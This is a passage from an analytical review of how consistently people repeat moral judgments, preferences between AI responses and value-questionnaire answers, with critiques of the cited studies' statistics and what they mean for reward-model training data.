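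Randomness in people's answers could explain some or all of the nine-point gap, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. A person with fixed priorities but some randomness in each answer would also produce models that disagree more than those of the artificial decision-maker, which never made an error. A fairer baseline would have included errors at the rate people made them.

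They were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than with each other. But they trained each model on all of a person's sessions when comparing different people, and on only one session when comparing a person with themselves, so scarce data affects the self-agreement figure more. Comparing the answers directly shows a larger gap. On the controversial pairs in the table, two answers from the same person matched about 81% of the time, and answers from different people about 54%.

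The larger study offers better evidence of drift. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between a person's session models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12). Noise alone would not produce a decline, so some people's priorities probably shifted a little over a period that averaged about eight days for those who finished. Both research teams could have run a cleaner test, since they repeated pairs within and across sessions. If people drift, their answers should match better within a session than across sessions, but the published stability figures pool the two.

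Keswani and colleagues then split participants at the median on the stability of their repeated answers and, separately, on the stability of their session models.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer as time went on |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then relied on fewer |
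| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with weights that shifted considerably |

These groups are approximate. The measure of model stability adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so the formula as printed gives lower totals to people who attended fewer sessions. Some of them may have been placed in an unstable group for that reason alone. The shifting weights of the 153 people in the last row are also hard to interpret, because erratic answers would change the estimated weights even if a person's priorities stayed the same. These people answered faster than the 55 in the row above, which suggests they deliberated less.

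People with stable answers relied more and more over the sessions on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that this could be mental fatigue, in which case a developer should prefer the earlier answers, given when people still considered every feature. It could also be learning. People may start with a complicated rule and simplify it as they work out what they care about, which would make the later answers the better guide. Sessions lasted about 22 minutes and were about two days apart, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off in between, but boredom with the task might not have. Spicer and colleagues saw a similar shift to simple rules in repeated choices between gambles, but no sign that the choices were improving.

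The people who kept using many features are no easier to classify. Their preferences might still be unformed, or they might think that each decision about a kidney deserves a fresh look. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot answer such questions from choices alone, even choices collected over several sessions, because these do not show why a person changed.

### Predicting people who waver

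Unstable answers make people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained small neural networks on some of each participant's choices and tested them on the rest. One network scored the two patients and compared the scores, as a reward model does with two AI responses. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's choices together. Its error rate differed by only 5 points between these two groups, but it made more errors in every group because it did not learn individual preferences as well.

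Some of the extra error is unavoidable. If a person departs from their usual choice 20% of the time, a model that always predicts their usual choice will still be wrong 20% of the time. High prediction error on such a person's answers therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned the wrong priorities. The unstable group also weighed more features, and a more complicated rule takes more data to learn.

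Drift had a smaller effect. For people who were unstable on both measures, the network's error rate rose with the number of questions since training when it had been trained on their first, third or fourth session. After training on the first session, a tenfold increase in the number of questions added about 3 points to the error rate. Over days, then, a developer would gain more from reducing noise than from keeping up with changing priorities. Changing priorities could matter more than noise over months or years, which Keswani and colleagues did not study.

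### What people said about their choices

The same study also collected value statements. At the end of the fifth session, the researchers asked the 132 people who had completed all five to rate how much each feature had influenced them and to rank the features by importance. Participants could also describe their strategy in words. The researchers then compared these statements with each feature's importance as estimated from the person's choices.

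The people with the most stable answers gave ratings that were furthest from their choices. They seemed to decide on very few features but rated several as important. The difference between groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and rankings and written descriptions showed no significant difference. The rating scale may be partly responsible, since it lets people call every feature important, while a ranking makes them put one above another. The researchers asked these questions only once, so the answers show how far people's statements diverge from their choices, but not whether people would repeat the statements. Asking after every session would have allowed a rare comparison between the stability of statements and that of choices.

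Interviews give limited evidence of how people's statements change. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. They first asked which features should matter, then had each person choose between patients in three pairs and explain the choices. Two of the pairs came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, where many participants had answered them inconsistently.

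While giving their reasons, four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. Two revised their view of dependents when the interviewer asked why they held it. Another had said a patient's working hours should not matter, but while comparing two patients began to treat the hours as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six people expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said more information might change those judgments. Many liked the idea of giving each feature a weight and adding up the results, but they could only say which features weighed more, not by how much.

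Keswani and colleagues read the changes as learning: deliberating made people notice considerations they had overlooked. If so, the revised statement is better than the original, and a retest that counted the change as an error would be misleading. But no one interviewed these people again, so the new opinions might have lasted no longer than the old ones. Four people out of 20 is also too few to estimate a precise rate, and each person gave opinions on several features, so most individual statements did not change. Still, the interviews show that a concrete choice can lead someone to abandon a general statement within minutes. An interviewer who stops at "what matters to you?" may record an opinion that the person would drop when faced with their first pair of patients.

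### Sacrificing one to save five

In *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* (2023), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave participants six sacrificial dilemmas, short stories in which someone can save a group by causing another person's death. In one, a surgeon could kill a patient and use the organs to save five others. In another, a visitor to a chemical plant could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. Participants rated each act from 1, "definitely should do it", to 7, "definitely should not do it". They rated the same dilemmas again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters renamed to make participants less likely to remember the stories. These ratings fall between pairwise judgments and value statements because they concern a particular case but do not ask for a choice between two similar options.

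For the 288 people who completed both rounds, the retest correlation averaged 0.66 across the dilemmas. About half of the ratings changed. In 14% of cases, people crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale, reversing their view on whether the character should act. In another 11%, they moved onto or off the midpoint. The average reversal covered 3.6 points.

A correlation of 0.66 corresponds to 73% agreement when scores are split at the median. Agreement counted directly among people who took a side both times was higher, at up to 84%. The surgeon's dilemma helps to explain the difference. Its correlation was only 0.61, but just 8% of people reversed their judgment, probably because most opposed the killing both times and differed only in how strongly. The gas dilemma's correlation was only somewhat lower, at 0.55, but 20% of people reversed. A developer who needs only a verdict would therefore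 find the surgeon's dilemma far more repeatable.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe their result as a replication of an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues, which also found a correlation of 0.66, but the match is largely a coincidence. The earlier figure was for each person's average over five yes-or-no dilemmas. If those dilemmas were parallel items, the Spearman-Brown formula would put the reliability of a single one at only 0.28. Part of the gap between 0.28 and 0.66 may come from the answer format, since a yes or no records less information than a seven-point rating.

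#### Whether reasons explain the changes

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether participants had reversed their judgments because they thought the dilemmas over during the week and changed their minds. A change of mind for good reasons should last, so they brought 241 of the participants back for a third round after another 6 to 8 days. People who had reversed their judgment between the first two rounds had almost five times the odds of reversing between the second and third as people who had not. This is what one would expect if people were nearly undecided about a dilemma and their answers varied from week to week.

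Two other tests supported the same conclusion. People who scored high on a questionnaire about openness to opposing evidence were no more likely to change their ratings. The 16% of participants who reported that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about at least one accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. Self-reports of this kind are unreliable, and some people who said they had changed their mind gave the same ratings as before. Still, the three results together make it unlikely that reflection caused most of the changes.

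The interviews about kidney allocation seem to suggest the opposite, but the settings were different. An interviewer kept asking people for their reasons, while participants in the dilemma study clicked through six stories once a week. People may revise their views for good reasons when prompted to deliberate, but waver for no particular reason otherwise.

Judgments also became more stable with repetition. Rehren reports that, for the same 241 people, the correlation rose from 0.67 between the first two rounds to 0.74 between the second and third, so dropout does not explain the increase. Participants may have settled into a view or begun to remember their answers. Even a perfectly repeatable judgment could depend on the form of the question. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies that people could reverse their judgment of which of two acts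 in a sacrificial dilemma was more moral when asked in a different way, as they do with preferences between bets.

#### Dilemmas compared with general moral statements

Rehren expected judgments about dilemmas to be less stable than agreement with general moral statements, such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed." To test this by comparing single items with single items, Rehren calculated a separate retest correlation for each statement in a moral questionnaire, using responses from an existing panel study. Averaged within each of the questionnaire's five topics, the correlations were 0.68 to 0.73 after about two and a half years. The correlation for the dilemmas was 0.67 after one week.

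Rehren concluded that the two kinds of judgment are similarly stable. The two studies had different participants, though, and a group with more varied moral views will show higher correlations even if its members are no steadier. The similar correlations over the much longer panel study could therefore reflect more varied views among its participants rather than steadier responses to the statements. In another sample that answered the same questionnaire twice, a month apart, the correlations for the five topics ranged from 0.46 to 0.75.

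## Judgments of AI responses made a second time

The kidney and dilemma studies used short cases that researchers had designed. Annotators comparing AI responses read longer texts that can differ in accuracy, tone and length at once. Few researchers have asked anyone to judge the same pair of responses twice.

### Ten people, three days apart

The most direct retest comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which studied whether people like chatbots to use remembered information about them. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories. For each query, a language model wrote one reply that used facts about the participant and one that did not. The researchers kept the 15 pairs per person with the largest relevant differences. Participants rated one reply as much better or slightly better, or both as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the pairs again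 without seeing their earlier answers.

The second judgment matched the first in 68% of comparisons (51 of 75). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) for pairs where one reply was first judged much better, and 58.6% (17 of 29) for pairs where it was first judged slightly better.

Ten people are too few to estimate these figures precisely. The simple 95% interval of 57% to 79% is too narrow, because each person supplied seven or eight of the comparisons. Even a correlation of 0.1 between one person's results would make the 75 comparisons worth only about 45 independent ones and widen the interval to between 54% and 82%. That range runs from close to chance to the consistency of people who chose between gambles or kidney patients.

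The gap of 15 percentage points between strong and slight preferences is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 11, and could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless built and tested their reward model on strong preferences only, leaving out 382 of 673 untied judgments. They may well have been right that slight preferences are less stable, since people also wavered most over kidney patients they valued about equally. But the retest is too small to show how much information the discarded judgments contained.

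The 68% is also hard to compare with other figures because participants had preferred one reply in all 75 pairs the first time, and switching to "about the same" counted as a change. In the full dataset, participants chose that option 18% of the time. If they chose it as often in the second session, 13 or 14 of the 24 changes were ties and only 10 or 11 were reversals. Agreement among pairs where the person preferred one reply both times would then be about 83%, similar to the figures for gambles and kidneys. Ties were probably rarer than that, because these pairs had not been ties the first time, so the comparable figure should be between 68% and 83%.

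### Other repeated judgments

In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Du (2025) had annotators judge 10% of their response pairs again after a week. Self-agreement was 0.73 for five people who made a simple choice and 0.76 for five others who used a five-point scale. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because Du gives no formula for self-agreement and exact matches should be harder on five points than on two. The difference between them is also small compared with the reported standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.11. The study is too poorly documented to be strong evidence, although its figure for simple choices is close to the one from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

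Other researchers have repeated a few items in a larger task as a quality check. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) repeated three items for each of three people evaluating AI-generated images. The evaluators gave the same answer on eight of the nine repeats (89%), but a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 57% to 98%.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate how similar two AI responses were, from 1 to 5. Each person saw three pairs a second time, with the two responses in reverse order and at least 12 other items in between. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. Two different people's ratings were within one point only 78% to 84% of the time. Most of the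 disagreement between annotators therefore came from lasting differences in how they judged similarity. People may judge similarity more consistently than preference, but these annotators may also have remembered their answers, since the repeats came in the same session.

| Study | What people judged | People | Time between judgments | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which of two AI replies they preferred | 10 | Three days | 51 of 75 (68%) |
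| Du | Which of two AI responses was better | 5 | One week | 0.73, measure undefined |
| *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* | AI-generated images | 3 | Same evaluation | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of two AI responses, 1 to 5 | 8 | Same session | 16 to 19 of 24 (67% to 79%) |

### Drift over a labelling job

Annotators often work for days or weeks, and their standards could change in that time. A good way to check is to present items in random order and include some hidden repeats. If an annotator then starts to give a certain label more often, the change must come from the annotator, because later items are no different on average from earlier ones.

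*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used this design, but with sentences from research papers instead of AI responses. Two annotators labelled the sentences, partly according to whether they found the phrasing annoying. On 80 hidden repeats each, one kept the same label 61 times (76%) and the other 67 times (84%). The more consistent annotator nevertheless drifted between batches, calling 5.6% of the sentences from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, labelled on a different day, with no trend inside either batch. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the annotator labelled the second, so knowledge of the early results may have affected the labels. The shift barely showed in the hidden repeats, where two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed from it. A rise of 4.4 percentage points would produce only three or four changes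 in 80 repeats, so a developer who checked only retest agreement could easily miss drift of this size.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest a reason why drift might affect many annotators in the same way. The same companies may employ people both to screen disturbing content and to compare AI responses, and prolonged distress could change which responses they prefer. In their model, each response has a score that depends on the annotator's state s, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies within each state:

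P(a chosen over b, in state s) = σ(R(q, a | s) − R(q, b | s))

A reward model learns from preferences averaged over all the states annotators were in when they labelled. Suppose annotators are indifferent between a soothing reply and a practical one when rested, but pick the soothing one 70% of the time when distressed. If 40% of the labels come from distressed people, the soothing reply wins 58% of comparisons and gets a higher score, and collecting more labels under the same conditions will not correct this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this idea as a hypothesis with a plan to test it, and have no measurements yet. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference ranking.

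### Ratings of similar prompts in PRISM and PluriHarms

When no retest was planned, researchers can search existing datasets for cases where someone happened to judge nearly the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with PRISM, in which people scored AI responses, and PluriHarms, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain ratings, so the results do not show how often people would repeat a pairwise judgment. Raters must also decide each time what a score such as 70 means, which adds variation that a choice between two responses avoids.

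To find near-repeats, the researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how closely the lists matched. Two prompts counted as near-repeats if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated an identical prompt twice. Two ratings of such prompts by the same person counted as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

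The threshold limits what these rates can show. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. If shifts are normally distributed around zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation in either direction, however careful the annotators are.

The PluriHarms rate also covers only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other. An annotator who rated those two prompts 20 points apart could be right. Their more detailed breakdown for these four pairs implies 286 differences of more than 15 points, but they report only 240 for all seven, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or follow a different definition. The other three pairs are a better test because their prompts differed only in wording. In those pairs, 29.2% of ratings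 differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

The PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, far above the overall 19.9%, and the reported average difference across all pairs is 23.7 points. If 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 on average to bring the overall average to 23.7. The 56.4% and the 23.7 might both be explained by averaging within each annotator first, if a few consistent people supplied most of the pairs. In that case, 19.9% would understate how inconsistent a typical annotator was.

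#### The 44 identical cases

PRISM includes some repeats in which one person rated the same response to the same prompt from the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these cases and found that the ratings differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 once and 54 another time.

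They classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts of the measurement, such as careless reading, and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. But they picked these cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the 57% is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are among all judgments in PRISM. Retest agreement can't be calculated from the 44 cases either without the number of identical cases that people rated consistently.

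Ghafouri and colleagues also found that all inconsistent answers on generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, while most of those on value-laden content were constructed preferences. This follows largely from their definitions, which count an inconsistent answer as a non-attitude if the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, and as a constructed preference if there are several reasonable ways to judge the content.

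#### When filtering changes the verdict

Inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts as less harmful on average. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

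Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments, but the scale could produce the same pattern. Someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 can never break the 15-point rule, while someone who uses the whole scale can break it by distinguishing between two prompts that differ. Filtering would then favour people with severe or undiscriminating standards as well as those with stable ones. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also flip some close majorities, so the 18.6% means little without that comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it in advance.

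### Non-attitudes

The term comes from research on public opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at other times. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to be answering almost at random. Later researchers suggested that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering a "don't know" option can greatly change the distribution of answers.

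Annotators may switch between two replies when they judge them again, either because they find the replies equally good or because they have no basis for judging them (a non-attitude). Similar reward model scores are appropriate in the first case, but in the second they would represent a view that nobody holds. Offering annotators a "no opinion" option separate from "equally good" would help to distinguish the two cases.

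Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be more direct than answering an abstract political question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect more non-attitudes when annotators judge matters such as political neutrality, emotional support or how to answer a controversial request, but they do not claim that annotation is generally like Converse's surveys.

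One objection is that a better noise model would solve the problem, since developers can already extend the Bradley-Terry model to let noise vary by annotator or item. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies: developers should drop non-attitudes, reword confusing questions and keep weak preferences. This is a good reply. They also reply that the noise leans towards permissive judgments, but this claim rests on the PluriHarms correlation and shares its weaknesses.

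Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as the explanation, because inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear cases consistently, and because it varies with wording and content. Neither point rules out occasional lapses in attention. A person can pass a check and still click carelessly when rating a greeting, where little seems to depend on the answer. In that case the difference may not matter much to a developer, since a careless rating is as uninformative as one with no opinion behind it.

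Random errors average out over a large dataset, but a shared reaction to wording does not. Retests need not be expensive, because a developer can repeat a small sample of items. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody knows how common non-attitudes are across real training data or how much harm they do.

### Choices that researchers secretly swapped

In experiments on choice blindness, a researcher asks a person to choose between two options, secretly presents the rejected one as their choice, and asks them to explain why they chose it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted this method to AI responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public preference dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of the 20 trials,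 the page showed the response the participant had rejected.

Participants reported the swap on only 18 of 200 trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never reported one. One participant chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and picked the one about the planet Venus shining in the morning sky. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

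The 9% probably understates how many people noticed something, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the response was the wrong one. Eleven people reported at least one swap this way, and nine others described the manipulation only in a questionnaire afterwards. Together they made up 40% of participants. Some of the written reasons also fitted the response the person had originally chosen, even though the person had not objected to the one on the screen. Others were too vague to match to either response.

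The swap tests whether people remember which text they picked and are willing to say that the page is wrong, while a retest shows both texts again and asks for a new choice. The participant in the example might choose the Venus explanation every time, scoring 100% on a retest, and still miss every swap. Someone with an excellent memory who chose by tossing a coin would catch every swap but match their earlier choice only about half the time. The 91% of swaps that went unreported is therefore not an error rate for preference labels. In ordinary annotation nobody swaps the responses, and the dataset records the one the annotator clicked. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, but the swapping experiment does not show how many real labels are wrong.

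The experiment is more informative about reasons. If people can sincerely explain a choice they did not make, then an explanation collected after a real choice may describe the text on the screen rather than what led the person to pick it. This matters for developers who ask annotators to justify their choices to learn what they value. The swap might also affect a later retest. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face or political opinion went on to favour it in later choices. Wu did not test for this effect by showing participants the AI responses again.

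### Scoring responses singly and choosing between them

People who choose one bet over another often put a higher price on the one they rejected. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether something similar happens with AI responses. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for single responses, and choices between pairs of responses, with "equal" as an option. They then converted the scores into preferences and compared these with the choices for 500 pairs. The preferences differed from the choices about 59% of the time.

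In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. This happened in 45% of the comparisons, while the two formats produced opposite preferences in only 14%. One group of 13 people gave the scores and a different group of 13 made the choices, so the figures reflect both the effect of the format and ordinary disagreement between annotators.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided this problem by having the same 33 computer science students do both tasks. The students rated single responses from 1 to 5. At a different time and in a different order, they compared the same responses in pairs and either chose one or said they had no preference. Two students judged each of the 720 pairs.

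| Study | Who gave scores and choices | Same result in both formats | Tie in one format only | Opposite preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Different people | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | The same people | 60% | 28% | 12% |

When students took a side in both formats, they reversed themselves between 17% and 23% of the time, depending on how many of the matching results were ties. People switch about as often when they face the same pair of gambles twice. Ties made up about 20% of answers in each format, which implies that about 6% of pairs were ties in both. By this rough calculation, students favored the same response in both formats for about 54% of pairs, so a student who chose one response also rated it higher about 68% of the time (54% divided by 80%). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found the same rate of agreement over three days, and it also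 counted a move to a tie as a change. The match may be accidental, because the people and the responses were different and Dsouza and Kovatchev did not retest either format. Still, ordinary wavering could explain their results. With the gambles, by contrast, choices and prices disagreed in nearly half of all cases, almost always in the same direction.

Evidence of a consistent direction would settle the matter, but there is little of it for AI responses. Lichtenstein and Slovic sorted their bets into safer and riskier ones and showed that pricing favoured the riskier ones. Researchers would have to sort AI responses by some feature in the same way. Bansal and colleagues found an example in which annotators who chose between two responses liked the denser one for its detail, while those who scored it alone marked it down for its density. But on average, preferred and rejected responses were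 almost equally long.

Bansal and colleagues also selected a chatbot's responses using two reward models, one trained on choices and the other on scores. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-trained model raised the chatbot's win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. This suggests that choosing and scoring favor different responses, though with 553 test instructions, sampling error could account for much of the difference in gains.

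Many developers prefer choices to scores because they expect choices to be more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev found little sign of this. Two students agreed on which response was better 59% of the time when choosing and 54% when their scores were compared, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.38. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found a clearer advantage for choices among experts judging aesthetic quality. The correlation between each expert's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for choices and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. The experts used the scale very differently. One gave 10% of items an extreme score (1 or 5), while another gave 81% of items an extreme score. Both comparisons measure agreement between people, and an expert who uses the scale unusually could still repeat every score exactly.

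### Cycles among AI responses

Nobody seems to have measured how often one person's choices between AI responses form a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports cycle rates only for AI judges: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

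Cycles in a group's choices are easier to look for, but they can appear even when everyone in the group is consistent. Three designers with consistent rankings can still form a majority cycle if their rankings differ as the adviser's did on her three teaching days. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgments of AI-generated graphics, uses majority cycles to test for factions. A weak ranking that everyone shares should produce fewer cycles than random answers, while groups with conflicting tastes should produce more.

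Pooled choices can also conflict with the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose image model A beats B in 60% of comparisons and B beats C in 70%. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that A will beat C 78% of the time. A weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, requires only that A beat C at least 70% of the time. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports violations of this condition in people's pooled judgments of image-generating models. But in all three datasets it examined, covering text, images and video, one model beat each of the others in a majority of comparisons. Some violations are likely to occur by chance when each percentage comes from a limited number of judgments.

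To measure cycles in individuals, researchers would need the same person to judge all three pairs among three responses, preferably several times. They would also have to allow for a lot of noise. People who picked their favoured response with probability 0.8, which corresponds to the 68% agreement in the ten-person retest, would produce a cycle in 16% of triples even if each had a consistent ranking.

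## Value questionnaires and card sorts repeated after weeks and years

Social scientists usually think of values as deeply rooted and slow to change, so a value questionnaire is of little use to them if a person's results change every month. Psychologists have retested value questionnaires since the 1930s, at intervals from a few minutes to twenty years, so the retest record is much longer for value statements than for judgments of AI responses. Most of the results are correlations, and they do not all describe the same kind of stability.

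### How the instruments work

In the Rokeach Value Survey, developed by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, people rank the values in two lists of 18. One list contains terminal values, or states worth reaching, such as "freedom (independence, free choice)". The other contains instrumental values, or ways of behaving, such as being courageous. In the best-known version, each value is on a movable label, so people can rearrange the list until they are satisfied.

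Another psychologist, Shalom Schwartz, groups values into ten broad kinds, including power, tradition, and benevolence (care for the people close to you). In his Schwartz Value Survey, people rate more than 50 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) recommends a more concrete questionnaire for large surveys, the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and answer "How much like you is this person?" by choosing one of six options from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The score for each value is an average over a few portraits. The European Social Survey used a version with 21 portraits until recently. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*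 (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes its replacement, which has 20 single statements, such as "It is important to this person to be humble."

Best-worst versions of Schwartz's questionnaire replace ratings with choices. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which people see 21 sets of five values and pick the most and least important in each. A set might include wealth, tradition, excitement, loyalty and the protection of nature. Each value appears in five sets, and each pair of values appears together exactly once.

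In a card sort, people place cards in piles by importance or a similar standard. *The Stability of Values and Value Systems* (Hollen, 1967) describes one by the psychologist Milton Rosenberg, in which people sort 35 cards, such as "having a steady income", into 21 categories from maximum satisfaction to maximum dissatisfaction. A Q-sort also fixes how many cards may go in each pile, usually few at the ends and many in the middle, while the card sorts that counsellors use often have only a few piles, which can be any size. Everyone sorts the same cards, whereas the values cards that a chatbot writes from an interview differ from person to person.

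### Three kinds of stability

A retest can show whether a person puts the values in the same order again, whether people who scored higher than others on a particular value still do, or whether the group's average ordering has stayed the same. Stability can be high in one of these senses and absent in another.

Suppose everyone ranks honesty, loyalty and kindness above wealth, fame and excitement, but nobody has a view about the order within either trio, so each person orders both trios at random every time. One person's two rankings will correlate at a respectable 0.77 on average, but so will the rankings of two strangers, because the correlation comes entirely from the ordering that everyone shares. The retest correlation for honesty across people will be zero, since those who ranked it first last time are no more likely than anyone else to do so again. The average ranking of a large group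 will hardly change.

Real people share less than this, but Schwartz reports broad agreement across more than 60 countries about which values matter most. In a sample of Israeli students, the average score was 4.63 for benevolence and 3.00 for power. The averages and spreads for all ten values imply that the orderings of two randomly chosen students would correlate at very roughly 0.3. A retest correlation for a whole ordering should therefore be compared with the correlation between different people, just as retest agreement should be compared with chance.

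Group averages are much more stable than individuals' answers. When the Israeli students answered both of Schwartz's questionnaires, the two sets of ten averages correlated at 0.95, and in a German sample they correlated at 0.99. Even two different Italian samples, questioned a year apart with different instruments, gave averages that correlated at 0.83. One retest of the 18-value Rokeach survey found no significant shift between the two rankings overall, yet the correlations for single values ranged from 0.13 to 0.78 for terminal values and from 0.12 to 0.62 for instrumental ones. A developer can therefore rely on such instruments more for learning what a population values than for learning what a particular user values.

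### Retests after a few weeks

Hollen, a student of Rokeach's, examined early versions of the survey with 12 values in each list. In the first version, 210 students ranked the values twice, seven weeks apart, and the median correlation between a student's two rankings was 0.65 for both lists. Hollen calculated that the correlation would still be 0.62 even if every value moved three places.

That hypothetical case also lets us compare rankings with choices. Twelve values form 66 pairs. If every value moves three places, 18 pairs reverse and 48 keep their order, for 73% agreement, compared with about 82% for gambles and 81% for difficult choices between kidney patients. The comparison is rough, because the students had seven weeks to change their minds, while people who judged gambles or patients often faced the same pair again within the hour or within days. On the other hand, the 66 pairs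 include easy ones, such as a student's first-ranked value against their last. Asking about values in the abstract did not make the comparisons unusually repeatable.

Most of the movement came from the middle of the list. In the first version, the terminal value a student ranked first moved by a median of about half a place, the one ranked last by a third of a place, and the one ranked sixth by two and a half places. A value at the top has more room to move than one in the middle, so the limits of the scale cannot explain this. Hollen suggests that people see a few values as much more or much less important than the rest. "Salvation" was the steadiest value, perhaps because religious people rank it near the top and others near the bottom.

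Rosenberg's card sort did better, with a median correlation of 0.88 over four to five weeks. Only 12 people took part, and the choice of cards could also matter. Rokeach had removed values that nearly everyone ranked high or low, because they did not distinguish between groups, which left people to order 12 things they mostly approved of. Hollen points out that adding "disrespectful" and "cowardly" to the list would make the rankings more reliable, because almost everyone would put them last every time. Adding items that everyone agrees on raises the retest correlation without providing more information about any individual's values.

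Schwartz reports test-retest correlations across people for each of the ten values in the Portrait Values Questionnaire. They ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 among Israeli students after two weeks, with an average of 0.81, and from 0.62 to 0.82 among German students after six weeks, with an average of 0.73. With averages like these, if people were split at the median each time, about 80% of the Israeli students and 76% of the German students would fall in the same half twice. Schwartz gives no sample sizes, and the lower German figures could reflect the longer gap, the different students or both. A separate questionnaire about what gives life meaning was no less stable after the longer of two similar gaps. Its scores for faith, security, community, personal growth and sustainability had an average retest correlation of 0.83 after four weeks in one group of 38 people, and 0.84 after two months in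 another group of 100.

### Lasting change over years

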